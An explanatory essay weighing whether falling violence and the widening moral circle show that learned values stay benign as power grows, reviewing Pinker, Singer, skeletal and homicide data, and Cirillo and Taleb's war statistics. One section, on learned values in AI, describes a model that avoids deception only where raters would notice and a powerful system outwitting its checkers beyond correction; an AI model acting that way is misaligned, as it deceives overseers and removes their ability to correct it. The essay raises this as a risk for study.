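# Declining violence and moral circle expansion as evidence about values under growing power

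## The argument and its four premises

People in many parts of the world are much less likely to die by violence than their ancestors were, if the available counts are right. Over the same centuries, governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, and lawmakers began to protect groups that earlier generations had used without restriction, including some animals. The moral circle is philosophers' term for the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake, and it expands when new groups are included. Meanwhile, humans became far richer and gained technical powers that nobody had in the Middle Ages.

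Some writers treat this history as evidence about artificial intelligence. Humans learn their values largely from parents, neighbours, schools and books, and they seem to have become gentler as they grew stronger. Current AI systems also get their dispositions through a form of learning, so perhaps their values would stay benign, or improve, as they gain power. The economist Scott Sumner argued along these lines in a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* is a reply to that conversation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the same topics with Soares at another event.

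People who expect trouble often start from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. History cannot refute a claim about what is possible in principle. It could still be evidence about what usually happens to minds that learn their values, and that is how the argument uses it. It has four premises:

1. Violence fell.
2. The moral circle widened.
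3. Growing power or wealth brought these changes about, and did so by giving people better values.
4. The same would hold for trained AI systems.

The evidence on premise 1 consists of counts of violence, drawn from injuries on ancient skeletons, anthropologists' tallies of killings in stateless societies, medieval court records and lists of wars. Researchers disagree about whether the decades since 1945 are enough to establish a trend statistically. The evidence on premise 2 comes from laws and institutions, and from surveys that ask people whose welfare they care about. But as *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* points out, people judge the widening of the circle by their current moral standards, so a passing fashion would look just as much like progress as a lasting improvement would.

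Premise 3 is a causal claim that names both a cause (power or wealth) and the route by which it acts (better values). Experiments and surveys that compare richer with poorer people, or powerful with powerless people, test it directly, while historians' explanations of the declines test it indirectly. Testing premise 4 requires measuring what AI models value and do as they become more capable, along with some account of how closely a trained network resembles a person. Someone can accept that homicide has fallen and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think courts caused the decline and values had little to do with it.

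### Pinker's six declines and five forces

Most of the historical material comes from *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, which argues that violence has declined over long periods and at many scales, from wars between states to the spanking of children. Pinker groups the evidence into six declines.

| Decline | Period | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| Pacification Process | From about 5,000 years ago | Raiding and feuding, as states replaced life without government |
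| Civilizing Process | Late Middle Ages to the 20th century | Homicide in Europe, ten- to fiftyfold |
| Humanitarian Revolution | Mainly the 18th century | Judicial torture, execution for minor crimes, witch hunts, slavery |
| Long Peace | Since 1945 | Wars between great powers and between developed states |
| New Peace | Since 1989 | Civil wars, genocides, repression by autocrats, terrorism |
| Rights Revolutions | Since the late 1950s | Violence against minorities, women, children, gay people and animals |

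In his lecture *A History of Violence* (2011), Pinker put violent deaths at about 15 percent of all deaths in twenty archaeological samples, compared with roughly 3 percent worldwide in the twentieth century, including genocides and man-made famines. He said an English person today is about one-fiftieth as likely to be murdered as a medieval one was. By his count, Western European countries had started two new wars a year for six centuries, but they did not fight each other in the 65 years after 1945.

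Pinker attributes the declines to five historical forces. States took over the right to use force, a change he calls the Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's book. Commerce made other people worth more alive than dead. Women's interests and values won more respect ("feminization"). Literacy, travel and mass media gave people practice in seeing the world from a stranger's position ("cosmopolitanism"). Finally, people applied reasoning more widely to human affairs, so they came to treat violence as a problem to solve. He calls this last force the escalator of reason, an image he takes from the philosopher Peter Singer.

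Wealth itself is not on the list, which matters for premise 3. Pinker rejected affluence as a cause of the Humanitarian Revolution because English incomes hardly grew before the nineteenth century, and most of the reforms came in the eighteenth. Printing did take off early enough to be a cause. Book production was 25 times as efficient by 1700, and by the eighteenth century most men in England could read. On this account, one particular technology spread before the reforms, which is a much narrower claim than that power makes people kind. Pinker also concedes that peaceable societies tend to be richer, healthier, better educated and better governed, and that it is hard to tell which of these came first. A reviewer in Commonweal doubted whether declines spread over millennia, with quite different causes, fit together at all.

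Pinker's comments on reason are more promising material for an argument about AI. He told the Harvard Gazette (2011) that his most surprising discovery was that reason may be the most important of the "better angels", the faculties that hold violence back. If so, systems that reason better might behave better. But his later article *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (2013) describes reason as an open-ended capacity for producing ideas of every kind. Some of those ideas are ideologies, which the article lists among the motives for violence.

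That article also explains why Pinker does not need genetic change to explain the decline in violence. Two generations since 1945 could not have undone several million years of evolution, so the violent motives must still be there. Particular circumstances trigger them, and a person who leads an orderly life may never feel them, just as someone with an inborn fear of snakes feels nothing until a snake appears. The remaining explanations are that people learned better values or that they met fewer situations that provoke violence, and only the first would support the argument about AI.

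Pinker also does not offer the trends as a forecast. In his *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he defends the claim that violence fell, but not the claim that it cannot rise again. He does expect the humanitarian movements to keep making progress, but that is a judgment about particular practices, such as capital punishment and the beating of children.

### Singer's expanding circle

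The idea of a widening circle is much older than the statistics on violence. In his 1869 history of European morals, the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolence at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. He thought that different ages shared a direction of moral change, though not a single moral standard. Charles Darwin made a similar point in 1871, writing that once sympathy reaches everyone in a nation, only an artificial barrier keeps it from reaching everyone else (quoted in Stafforini, *Expanding circle*).

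Singer (1981) took Lecky's lines as the epigraph of *The Expanding Circle* and supplied a mechanism. The book begins with social animals that help their kin and repay favours. When such animals learn to talk, they can ask each other for reasons. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody touch hers. If they ask why the two cases differ, "because it benefits me" will persuade no one. She might say that she deserves more nuts because she is a good warrior, but then every equally good warrior deserves as many, and she loses her own claim when her skill fades. Even if her reason is insincere and self-serving, she has to put it in impartial terms, and the others can then hold her to it.

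The circle widens when people apply the same demand for justification to their group. Someone who has accepted that "because it is me" is no justification cannot consistently rely on "because it is my tribe". Singer compares this reasoning to stepping onto an escalator without being able to see the top. Similarly, people who cut notches in sticks to keep count did not know that the logic of numbers led to square roots and irrational numbers. He thinks the circle stops widening once it includes all beings that can feel pleasure or pain, because nothing anyone does can matter to a thing that feels nothing.

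Singer's historical cases show less steady progress than the image suggests. Plato urged Greeks not to enslave other Greeks, but did not extend the rule to anyone else. In 1790, revolutionary France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died there. Within a few years the Napoleonic Code restricted this protection to nationals of countries that did the same for the French, and France lifted that restriction only in 1819. Singer says full impartiality is only beginning to be accepted in ethical reasoning and is far from accepted in practice.

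Singer comes very close to premise 4 when he writes that wherever rational, social beings exist, even in a remote galaxy, their standards of conduct should tend toward impartiality, though he adds that the forces holding the tendency back could be much stronger or weaker than in humans. The word "social" is important here. The woman with the nuts has to justify herself because she wants the group's assent. A being that needed nobody's assent could reason extremely well and never have to justify itself. Singer would presumably reply that reasoning, once started, tends to continue on its own. He also admits that his account of how ethics began includes speculation that lacks hard evidence.

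### Three distinctions

Less violent conduct does not necessarily reflect better values. A man may leave his neighbour alone because he cares about her or because the police would catch him, and we cannot tell which from a count of killings. Pinker himself does not attribute the earliest decline to benevolence. He says imperial rulers suppressed tribal feuds because they could not tax dead subjects, much as a farmer stops his cattle from killing each other. Most of the peace-promoting inventions he lists in 2013, including government, trade and sanctions, change the incentives for violence. Humanistic ideas such as human rights come at the end of the list. But Pinker also reports that tolerance for violence fell alongside violence itself, and that attitudes often changed first. It matters how much of the decline came from incentives and how much from changed attitudes, because a peace that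 rests on punishment lasts only while somebody is able to punish.

Rates of violent death also differ from absolute numbers. A village of 1,000 people with five killings a year has a rate of 500 per 100,000. A country of 60 million with 600 killings a year has a rate of one per 100,000. Far more people are killed in the country, but each resident is far safer than a villager. Pinker defends rates by asking what chance a person alive at a given time had of becoming a victim. He argues that someone who counted only absolute numbers would have to prefer halving the population, with the murder rate unchanged, to cutting the murder rate by a third. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, also favors rates, which are the standard measure in criminology.

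Rates have their own problems, including the choice of denominator. Pinker compares atrocities across the centuries by dividing their death tolls by world population, which puts the Second World War, the deadliest event in absolute terms, only just in the top ten. The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert objected that the war lasted six years, while the Arab slave trade, which ranks above it, lasted more than a millennium. Pinker answered that the total harm matters more than the speed of killing. That is a fair point about harm, but dividing a death toll accumulated over a thousand years by world population does not give an annual rate.

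Population size is another difficulty for the argument. Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019) describes a 2017 study in which Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state and the countries that fought in the two world wars. The number of deaths rose with population among humans but had no relation to community size among chimpanzees. If size by itself affects how many people a war kills, a low rate of war deaths in a large state need not mean that its citizens are more peaceful.

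Finally, typical behaviour can improve while the worst case gets worse. Pinker suggests that three men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were responsible for a majority of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. He offers this as a sign of bad luck, and it may be, but it also means that the ordinary decency of hundreds of millions of people did not determine the death toll. In an analysis on its blog, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) accepted Pinker's main conclusion but found that a higher risk of extreme events, such as world wars and oppressive regimes, had offset a significant part of the fall in everyday violence, though probably not all of it. Because such rare events matter so much, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb also doubt that the long peace shows a real change. On nuclear weapons, Pinker concedes that nobody knows how to weigh an actual fall in many common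 kinds of death against a small chance of enormous loss of life.

### Learned values in AI systems

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They may write down principles for the model to follow, but they do not write honesty or kindness directly into the weights. The model's steady tendencies are a by-product of all those small adjustments. "Learned values"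 here means goals and concerns acquired through experience or training, whether or not the system feels anything.

Training of this kind acts on behavior, so a model that avoids deceiving people in general can earn the same scores as one that avoids it only where a rater might notice. The developers may not be able to tell the two apart until circumstances change, and growing power is a large change. A system that can run a company's computers, or outwit the people who check its work, has options that never came up in training, and if it uses them badly, its developers may no longer be able to correct it. The human record covers this case only in part, because humanity as a whole gained power over nature while most individuals went on living among others about as strong as themselves, who could resist or punish them. The worry about AI is that one system, or many copies of it, could become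 much stronger than everyone else.

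## Skeletons, field studies and court records of killing

For most of human history nobody counted killings. The only evidence from the time before governments is injured bones. Anthropologists have added reports on the foragers and small farming communities of the last two centuries. Pinker used the bones to estimate that violence caused about 15 percent of prehistoric deaths.

### Where the 15 percent came from

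Pinker's book charts 21 archaeological cases, which he took from two earlier compilations. One is in *War Before Civilization* (1996), where the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley concluded that war had probably caused between 7 and 40 percent of deaths in prehistoric communities. The other is in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), by the economist Samuel Bowles. Darwin had suggested that tribes whose members took risks for each other would defeat tribes whose members did not. Bowles compiled his cases to calculate whether enough people died in fights between groups for such self-sacrifice to spread by natural selection.

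For this he needed the share of all adult deaths that came from attacks by one group on another, including ambushes and revenge killings. He examined 34 sources, rejected 14 as unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, and left out sites with fewer than ten skeletons. He ended up with 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic cases, and the mean share was 14 percent in each set. The archaeological cases ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a burial ground in Nubia.

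In *Pinker's List* (2013), Ferguson, an anthropologist who thinks war began late in prehistory, went back to the publications behind all 21 of Pinker's cases and struck out seven. One, Gobero, had no violent deaths. Three had one victim each, who could just as well have been murdered as killed in war. The other three were duplicates. For example, Keeley and Bowles had both used the same cemetery in Brittany, and Pinker listed it twice under different names.

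These deletions raise the average slightly, to about 17 or 18 percent for the remaining fourteen cases, because six of the seven deleted cases had figures below 15 percent. Ferguson's more serious complaint is that the remaining cases are extreme. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, attackers massacred nearly 500 people in the fourteenth century, and the average includes this one village at 60 percent. Its inhabitants were farmers, and archaeologists regard the massacre as exceptional even for a very violent period. In the southern Plains before 500 AD, by contrast, only one skeleton out of 173 shows signs of a violent death. Leaving out Crow Creek alone would bring Pinker's average below 13 percent.

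The count of violent deaths at Jebel Sahaba, a Nubian burial ground, depends heavily on judgement. Its excavator found stone flakes in or close to 24 of 59 skeletons and took them for the remains of weapons. But most of the flakes are unworked chips, and some lay inside skulls that had no entry wound. Ferguson cites a bone specialist who accepts only 4 violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons.

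Gat (2015), who takes the opposite side from Ferguson, cites figures for violent death as high as 15 percent of adults and 25 percent of adult men. Our World in Data's *Data review* also finds that prehistoric and non-state societies were on average much more violent than modern states, though their levels of violence varied widely. Its compiler started from Pinker's sample, so it is not an independent check.

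### Counting skeletons instead of sites

Averaging across sites gives a graveyard with 20 people the same weight as one with 800. Another method is to pool the skeletons and calculate the share with signs of a lethal attack. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) collected causes of death for more than 600 human populations from the Palaeolithic to the present. In *Violence Before Agriculture*, Thomson and Halstead re-sorted the early skeletons in this collection to separate foragers from farmers. They did the work for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Pinker reviewed their work and expects it to become the standard reference, though he disagrees with some of its conclusions.

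| Group | Skeletons | With signs of lethal violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers before 14,000 years ago | 154 | 2 (1.3%) |
| Jebel Sahaba, two sites | 98 | 25 (26%) |
| All pre-agricultural people | 13,732 | 265 (1.9%) |
| Early farmers | 12,477 | 646 (5.2%) |
| Of these farmers, three Basketmaker sites | 199 | 123 (62%) |

The pooled figure for foragers is about an eighth of Pinker's. The gap between foragers and farmers depends partly on how we classify the Basketmakers of the American Southwest, who were moving from foraging to growing maize. Thomson and Halstead count them as farmers because maize was already a large part of their diet. Counting them as foragers would raise the foragers' share to 2.8 percent and lower the farmers' to 4.3 percent, so farmers would still appear more violent, but by a smaller margin.

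Nearly all of this evidence comes from foragers of the last 12,000 years, who may have lived quite differently from their ancestors. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but the 154 skeletons from before 14,000 years ago include only two victims, so one new grave with two murdered people would double the number of victims. There is also almost no evidence from Sub-Saharan Africa, where most humans lived for most of that time.

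Counts based on bones also miss some killings. A study of nineteenth-century arrow wounds found that only about a third damaged bone, and soil or animals can destroy the evidence later. Thomson and Halstead estimate that 10 to 30 percent of lethal attacks left no mark at the time of death, and they correct further for decay, but they admit that much of this is guesswork. Pinker's 15 percent also counts only visible injuries, so the fair comparison is with 1.9 percent.

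Gómez and colleagues estimated how much lethal violence one would expect from humans given their evolutionary ancestry. They compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and found that members of the same species cause about 0.3 percent of deaths on average. Related species tend to have similar levels, with such killing common among primates and rare among bats and whales. They used humans' position in the family tree to infer a level of 2 percent, which is close to what they found for prehistoric bands and tribes.

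In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson welcomed the 2 percent figure as very different from the usual 15 to 25 percent, but noted that the study gives no direct evidence of a genetic predisposition to kill. The close match is also partly an accident of measurement. If many killings left no mark on the bones, the true share among early humans was well above 2 percent. Thomson and Halstead suspect the share was this high because human fights were unusually likely to end in a death, not because humans fought unusually often or had a special liking for killing.

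### What field studies count

Anthropologists can often find out who killed whom and why, which bones rarely show. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard sample of the world's cultures, using other researchers' ratings to avoid biasing the selection. They recorded every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each society. They found 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi of Australia. Three societies had none.

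In 55 percent of the events with clear information, one person killed another. Common motives included rivalry over a woman, revenge and personal quarrels, and very few disputes were about resources. Ten of the societies had no killings carried out by more than one person. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of these events were homicides, some were feuds and only a minority were acts of war, and that Bowles and Pinker were wrong to describe war as prevalent among mobile foragers.

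Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* on the day their paper was published. He said that he had estimated the share of all deaths caused by fights between groups, and that his argument would hold even if most killings were personal. The Tiwi, for example, are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but in Bowles's table fights between groups caused 10 percent of Tiwi deaths, which is below his average. He also argued that a killing with a personal motive can still be part of intergroup conflict. Members of urban gangs often kill for revenge or over a particular man, but they still do it as a group.

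His other criticisms concern the sample. It leaves out settled foragers, such as the fishing peoples of British Columbia, some of whom fought a great deal. All 21 societies were under at least the formal authority of a state, which would have tried to stop raids. Fry and Söderberg also missed a series of raids in the Andaman Islands in which one tribe killed four members of other tribes, although they cite the ethnographer who described the raids. They had objected that some deaths in Bowles's data came from conflicts with people who were not foragers. Bowles replied that this was true of two of his 23 cases, and that leaving them out would lower his overall mean only from 14 to 13 percent.

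This dispute is about what kind of violence foragers engaged in. It does not settle how likely a forager was to die by violence, because Fry and Söderberg count events without relating them to the number of people at risk. Thomson and Halstead give annual rates, but for only eight societies, which they chose as the closest living equivalents of people before agriculture. The median is 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year.

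Annual rates are better than shares of deaths for comparing periods with different life expectancies. Suppose violence causes 10 percent of deaths in each of two societies of constant size, but people live 30 years on average in one and 100 in the other. In the first society, about 3,300 of every 100,000 people die each year, 330 of them violently. In the second, about 1,000 die, 100 of them violently. Although the shares are equal, the annual risk of violent death is more than three times as high in the first.

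On this measure, Thomson and Halstead find that the median forager society was about 1.7 times as deadly as the twentieth century, including its wars and genocides. Their corrected estimate from skeletons is about 1.4 times the twentieth-century rate. The gap with 2000 to 2019 is much larger, at thirteenfold or more, but that period is short and had no world war.

These ratios count deaths, and a wounded person in the twentieth century was more likely to survive than a wounded forager. If doctors saved two out of every five people who would otherwise have died of their injuries, that would explain the 1.7-fold difference even if attacks were equally common. Thomson and Halstead therefore think it is unclear whether foragers were more violent than people in the twentieth century. Medicine alone cannot explain a thirteenfold difference, because doctors would have to save twelve out of every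 thirteen such victims.

Infanticide complicates the comparison in the other direction because, as far as Thomson and Halstead know, none of their forager rates include it. Among the Hiwi of South America, anthropologists found that 40 percent of female infants and 14 percent of male infants had died violently. Other foragers had far lower figures, and fewer than half of the 34 groups in one sample practised infanticide at all. Parents often killed infants they could not feed. Anthropologists usually leave these deaths out, but the omission matters a good deal if the question is whose lives people protected.

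### Farmers, chiefs and the first states

Skeletal evidence suggests that violence rose when people learned to farm, whereas one might expect it to have fallen if growing power made people gentler. Thomson and Halstead attribute the increase mainly to war. Their explanation is that nomads own little worth stealing and can walk away from a dangerous neighbour, while farmers have stored food and a fixed village.

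The later trend was uneven too. Miguel Verdú, one of Gómez's co-authors, told the University of Granada that lethal violence increased greatly in societies ruled by chiefs and fell to very low levels in more complex ones. The size of that fall is doubtful. Thomson and Halstead found that the contemporary figure came mostly from yearbooks for 2000, 2001 and 2012 and left out both world wars. They did not use it in their own comparison.

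Joerg Baten and colleagues (2023) examined 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Middle East, dating from 12,000 to 400 BCE, for skull injuries and weapon wounds. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, declined through the Early and Middle Bronze Age as states grew, and rose again from about 1500 BCE. States existed throughout that last rise, so having a government was evidently not enough to keep violence down. People in the region had also gained much technical skill by then, including the use of iron, yet they attacked each other more often than their Bronze Age ancestors had.

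### Homicide since the Middle Ages

Written records give more detail about killings outside war. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected several hundred estimates of homicide rates in European towns and regions, some from as early as the thirteenth century. His English estimates average about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and about 7 in the sixteenth. By the nineteenth century the rate was below 2, and for much of the twentieth it was around 1. The rate therefore fell more than twentyfold, less than the fiftyfold fall Pinker reports for England. Italy had rates above 50 in the late Middle Ages and stayed violent for much longer than northern Europe.

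The medieval figures come from court records and from coroners' rolls, which listed sudden and suspicious deaths. Some killings were recorded in neither. Population is often a larger source of error, because nobody took a census and historians have to estimate it from tax lists and similar documents. A town with two killings a year has a homicide rate of 40 per 100,000 if 5,000 people lived there, but only 29 if 7,000 did. One bad year can also double a small town's rate. Errors of this size make any single estimate unreliable, but they can hardly explain a decline that appears in many places and continues for centuries.

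Better medical care is a more systematic source of error. Many medieval victims died slowly of infected wounds that a modern hospital would treat, so part of the fall in homicide must come from fewer deaths per stabbing. That part is limited, because the English rate had already fallen by more than nine tenths before surgeons began to use antiseptics in the 1860s, and doctors got antibiotics only in the 1940s. Medicine is a much bigger problem for comparisons within the twentieth century, when survival improved quickly and homicide rates changed by much smaller factors.

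Present-day homicide rates also vary more than differences in wealth would explain. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The FBI put the US rate at 5.0 in 2024, close to the world average and several times the rate in most of western Europe. American murders rose by more than a quarter in 2020 and later fell. Few people would attribute the rise or the fall to a change in how much Americans valued each other's lives.

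### Larger populations and lower rates

The comparisons so far assume that in societies where people are equally inclined to violence, the same share will die by it. Falk and Hildebolt found that war deaths rise with population. If the deaths rise more slowly than population does, this assumption is doubtful for war.

The standard form for such a relationship is a power law, D = aP^b, where D is the number of war deaths a year, P is the population, and a and b are constants. Dividing by P gives the death rate, aP^(b−1), which is the same in societies of every size if b is 1 and falls as the population grows if b is less than 1.

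For illustration only, let b be 0.75. If a group of 1,000 people loses 5 members a year in war, its rate is 500 per 100,000. A country of 10 million has 10,000 times as many people, so its deaths are higher by a factor of 10,000^0.75, or 1,000. It loses 5,000 people a year, a rate of 50 per 100,000, which is one tenth of the small group's. The example assumes no change in the constant a or in how kind people are, so the lower rate comes entirely from the larger population.

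The anthropologist Rahul Oka and colleagues (2017) break the relationship into two steps. The number of people a society sends to fight grows more slowly than its population, P, because a large society cannot send everyone to the front and does not need to. But deaths grow faster than the number of fighters. If fighters increase as P^x and deaths increase as the number of fighters to the power y, then deaths increase as P^(xy). With illustrative values of x = 0.6 and y = 1.25, the combined exponent is 0.75. In Oka and colleagues' data the combined exponent is below 1, so the share of people killed falls as societies grow. In a passage quoted by Vridar, they suggest that the lower risk may "merely be an emergent outcome of differential logistical constraints and group populations", and that it could change quickly if a society's needs changed.

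This is a good objection to inferring dispositions directly from war deaths, but the power law does not explain why people in large societies run a lower risk. One possible reason is logistics. Another is that large societies can only exist where someone keeps the peace inside them, in which case a low exponent partly reflects successful government. Early farmers do not fit the pattern well, since they generally lived in larger communities than nomadic foragers but a higher share of them died violently.

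The objection is also much weaker for homicide. England has roughly ten times as many people as it had around 1300. With an exponent of 0.75, that growth would reduce the homicide rate by a factor of only about 1.8, but the rate actually fell more than twentyfold. The English also kill fewer people in total each year than they did then, whereas any positive exponent would predict more killings as the population grew.

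### Enforcement or a change of heart

Foragers provide the clearest evidence that a group's homicide rate may not reflect its values. According to Thomson and Halstead, nomadic foragers commonly disapprove of violence. But they have no chiefs or courts to settle disputes, so a quarrel over a marriage can quickly lead to a death and then to a revenge killing. As a result, people with fairly peaceful values can have a higher homicide rate than people under a harsh government.

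Some foragers also became peaceful quickly. The explorer Knud Rasmussen found that the Inuit of the western Arctic trained young men for war and admired good killers, yet within a few decades they had become a very peaceful society. Killings also declined among the !Kung of southern Africa and the Ache of Paraguay. In every long-term decline that Thomson and Halstead found, people were giving up their traditional way of life and joining a state. Police and courts are an obvious explanation for such rapid change, but the same people were also meeting missionaries, traders and schoolteachers, so the timing alone does not rule out a change in values.

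The decline in English homicide leaves more room for changed attitudes as a cause. Most of it came before London got its first professional police force in 1829, over centuries when killers often had a good chance of escaping punishment. Royal courts hanged people for murder throughout that time, so enforcement may still explain much of the decline. But a man who no longer drew a knife over a tavern insult must also have come to see the insult, or the knife, differently. That is a change in what people felt they had to defend, and it need not have made anyone care more about strangers.

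## Cirillo and Taleb on the size of wars

Homicides happen one or two at a time, so a country's murder rate this year is a fairly good guide to its rate next year. A few wars account for most war deaths, so a half-century with few such deaths may only mean that no very large war happened to break out. In 1858 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that wars were steadily becoming less frequent. He noted that his country had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace and asked what share moral feelings had in the improvement, but both world wars followed within the next hundred years.

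In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb tell this story to warn against drawing a similar conclusion from the years since 1945. Pasquale Cirillo is a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events. They argue that the available data are not enough to establish a decline in war, and that Pinker explained a trend without first checking that it existed.

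### Why averages mislead

The 565 conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's data have a mean death toll of 1,067,568. The median is 40,000, and three quarters of the conflicts killed fewer than 182,000 people. A few enormous conflicts raise the mean far above the toll of a typical one. The Second World War alone, with about 73 million deaths, accounts for 12 percent of the total.

Human heights behave very differently from war sizes. In his talk *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017), Spagat, an economist who studies armed conflict, illustrates the difference with two bets. He would bet all his wealth that no student taller than three metres will walk into his classroom next year, because such a student is practically impossible. He would not bet it that the next ten years will pass without a war that kills ten million people, even though such a war is very unlikely.

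A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large events account for much of the total, so that averages settle slowly or not at all. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds a size K is proportional to K^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Suppose size is measured in deaths. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so together they add only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones, and the average soon settles. If α is two thirds, they are only about 4.6 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more than twice as many deaths as the one before, and the average keeps jumping as larger events set new records.

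Wars resemble the case where α is two thirds. In the data, a war with at least 5 million deaths came every 93 years on average and one with at least 50 million every 346 years, so wars above the tenfold higher threshold were less than four times as rare.

An average taken over a few decades will therefore usually be too low, because most periods of that length miss the largest wars. A single huge war is enough to show that such wars can happen, but it takes much more data to show that they have become less likely. Collecting more records cannot remove a further bias. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1960, there might be no historians left to count its victims, so the history we can study is one in which the worst did not happen.

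### The list of wars

In 1948, the English polymath Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) tried to extend the record to two thousand years, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against the Islamic State, which was still going on in 2015. They took the figures from encyclopedias of war and from earlier compilations, including Pinker's. To keep their data comparable with these sources, they also included the victims of some dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's.

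Cirillo and Taleb left out conflicts with fewer than 3,000 deaths, counting both soldiers and civilians. Historians are much more likely to have recorded large wars, and usually more than one source gives the death toll for these. Small wars would also barely change the average. Even so, 504 of the 565 conflicts took place after 1500, which must be largely because earlier records are lost. The list includes no conflicts in the Americas or Australia from before Europeans arrived. They think it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa have overlooked a war with a million or more victims, and the argument depends mostly on wars of that size.

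The death tolls are often little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million. Pinker used the highest one, but it comes from a drop in the census, and the rebellion may have scattered the officials who did the counting. What should count as one war is also unclear. Pinker treats the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as a single event, while historians divide them into 12 to 55 conflicts. Lumping them together makes the Middle Ages look worse than they were. Cirillo and Taleb address this by splitting long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years.

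To compare wars across the centuries, Cirillo and Taleb multiply each death toll by the ratio of the world population in 2015 to the population at the time. The An Lushan rebellion killed 13 million people when the world population was 240 million, which is equivalent to about 390 million deaths today. The equivalent for the Second World War is about 228 million. They dislike this rescaling because it inflates ancient wars and so makes war appear to have declined. They run every analysis on both the raw and the rescaled figures.

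They tested how much errors in the data matter by rerunning their analysis on altered versions of the data. In one test, they drew each death toll at random from between the lowest and highest estimates. In another, repeated 100,000 times, they removed up to a tenth of the larger wars. The tail exponent hardly moved. It depends on the relative sizes of wars, so doubling every death toll, for example, would not change it at all. However, the tests do not cover the possibility that historians recorded a growing share of wars over the centuries, which could hide a real decline in their number. Outsiders have also found it hard to check the list of wars. Spagat complained in 2017 that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share it.

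### A ceiling on death tolls

No war can kill more people than there are. This obvious fact causes a technical problem, because the usual methods for heavy-tailed data assume that there is no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb deal with it by stretching the scale so that the limit moves out to infinity. Let L be the smallest death toll in the analysis and H the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015. They replace each rescaled death toll Y with

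φ(Y) = L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where log is the natural logarithm. When Y equals L, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and φ(Y) is simply L. As Y approaches H, the fraction approaches zero, and φ(Y) grows without limit. The formula barely changes any war that has actually happened. The Second World War goes from 228 million to about 232 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 to about 5 billion, and one that killed 99 percent would go from 7.1 to about 33 billion.

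The next step is to fit a curve to the largest values. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. In this family, the probability that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than w is (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ depends on the units and the threshold. The shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is, and for very large events the curve approaches a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ. The variance is infinite if ξ is above 1/2, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is above 1.

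Cirillo and Taleb estimate a shape parameter of 1.50 (a tail exponent of 0.67) from the raw death tolls of the 331 wars with more than 25,000 deaths. For rescaled death tolls above 145,000, the shape is 1.59 (a tail exponent of 0.63), both before and after the stretching. All the shape estimates are about four standard errors or more above 1, so the mean appears to be infinite. Taken literally, an infinite mean would imply that a war will eventually kill everyone.

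Since deaths cannot exceed the population, the true mean must be finite. To find it, Cirillo and Taleb undo the stretching and calculate the average death toll that the fitted curve implies between L and H. They call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. For wars above 145,000 rescaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about 2.1 times the ordinary average of 17.7 million. The ratio is 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 and 1.85 with a threshold of one million.

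The idea that past averages understate the danger is sound, but the figure of 36.9 million is much less certain than it looks. Changing the shape parameter by one standard error changes the figure by about a third. The worst event in the data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed some 19 percent of the people then alive. With the published parameters, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than that. The data include no wars that deadly, so the result depends on the assumption that the same curve continues up to near-extinction. Cirillo and Taleb's later estimate that one war in a thousand would kill at least 800 million people depends on the same assumption.

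### Sixty years without a very large war

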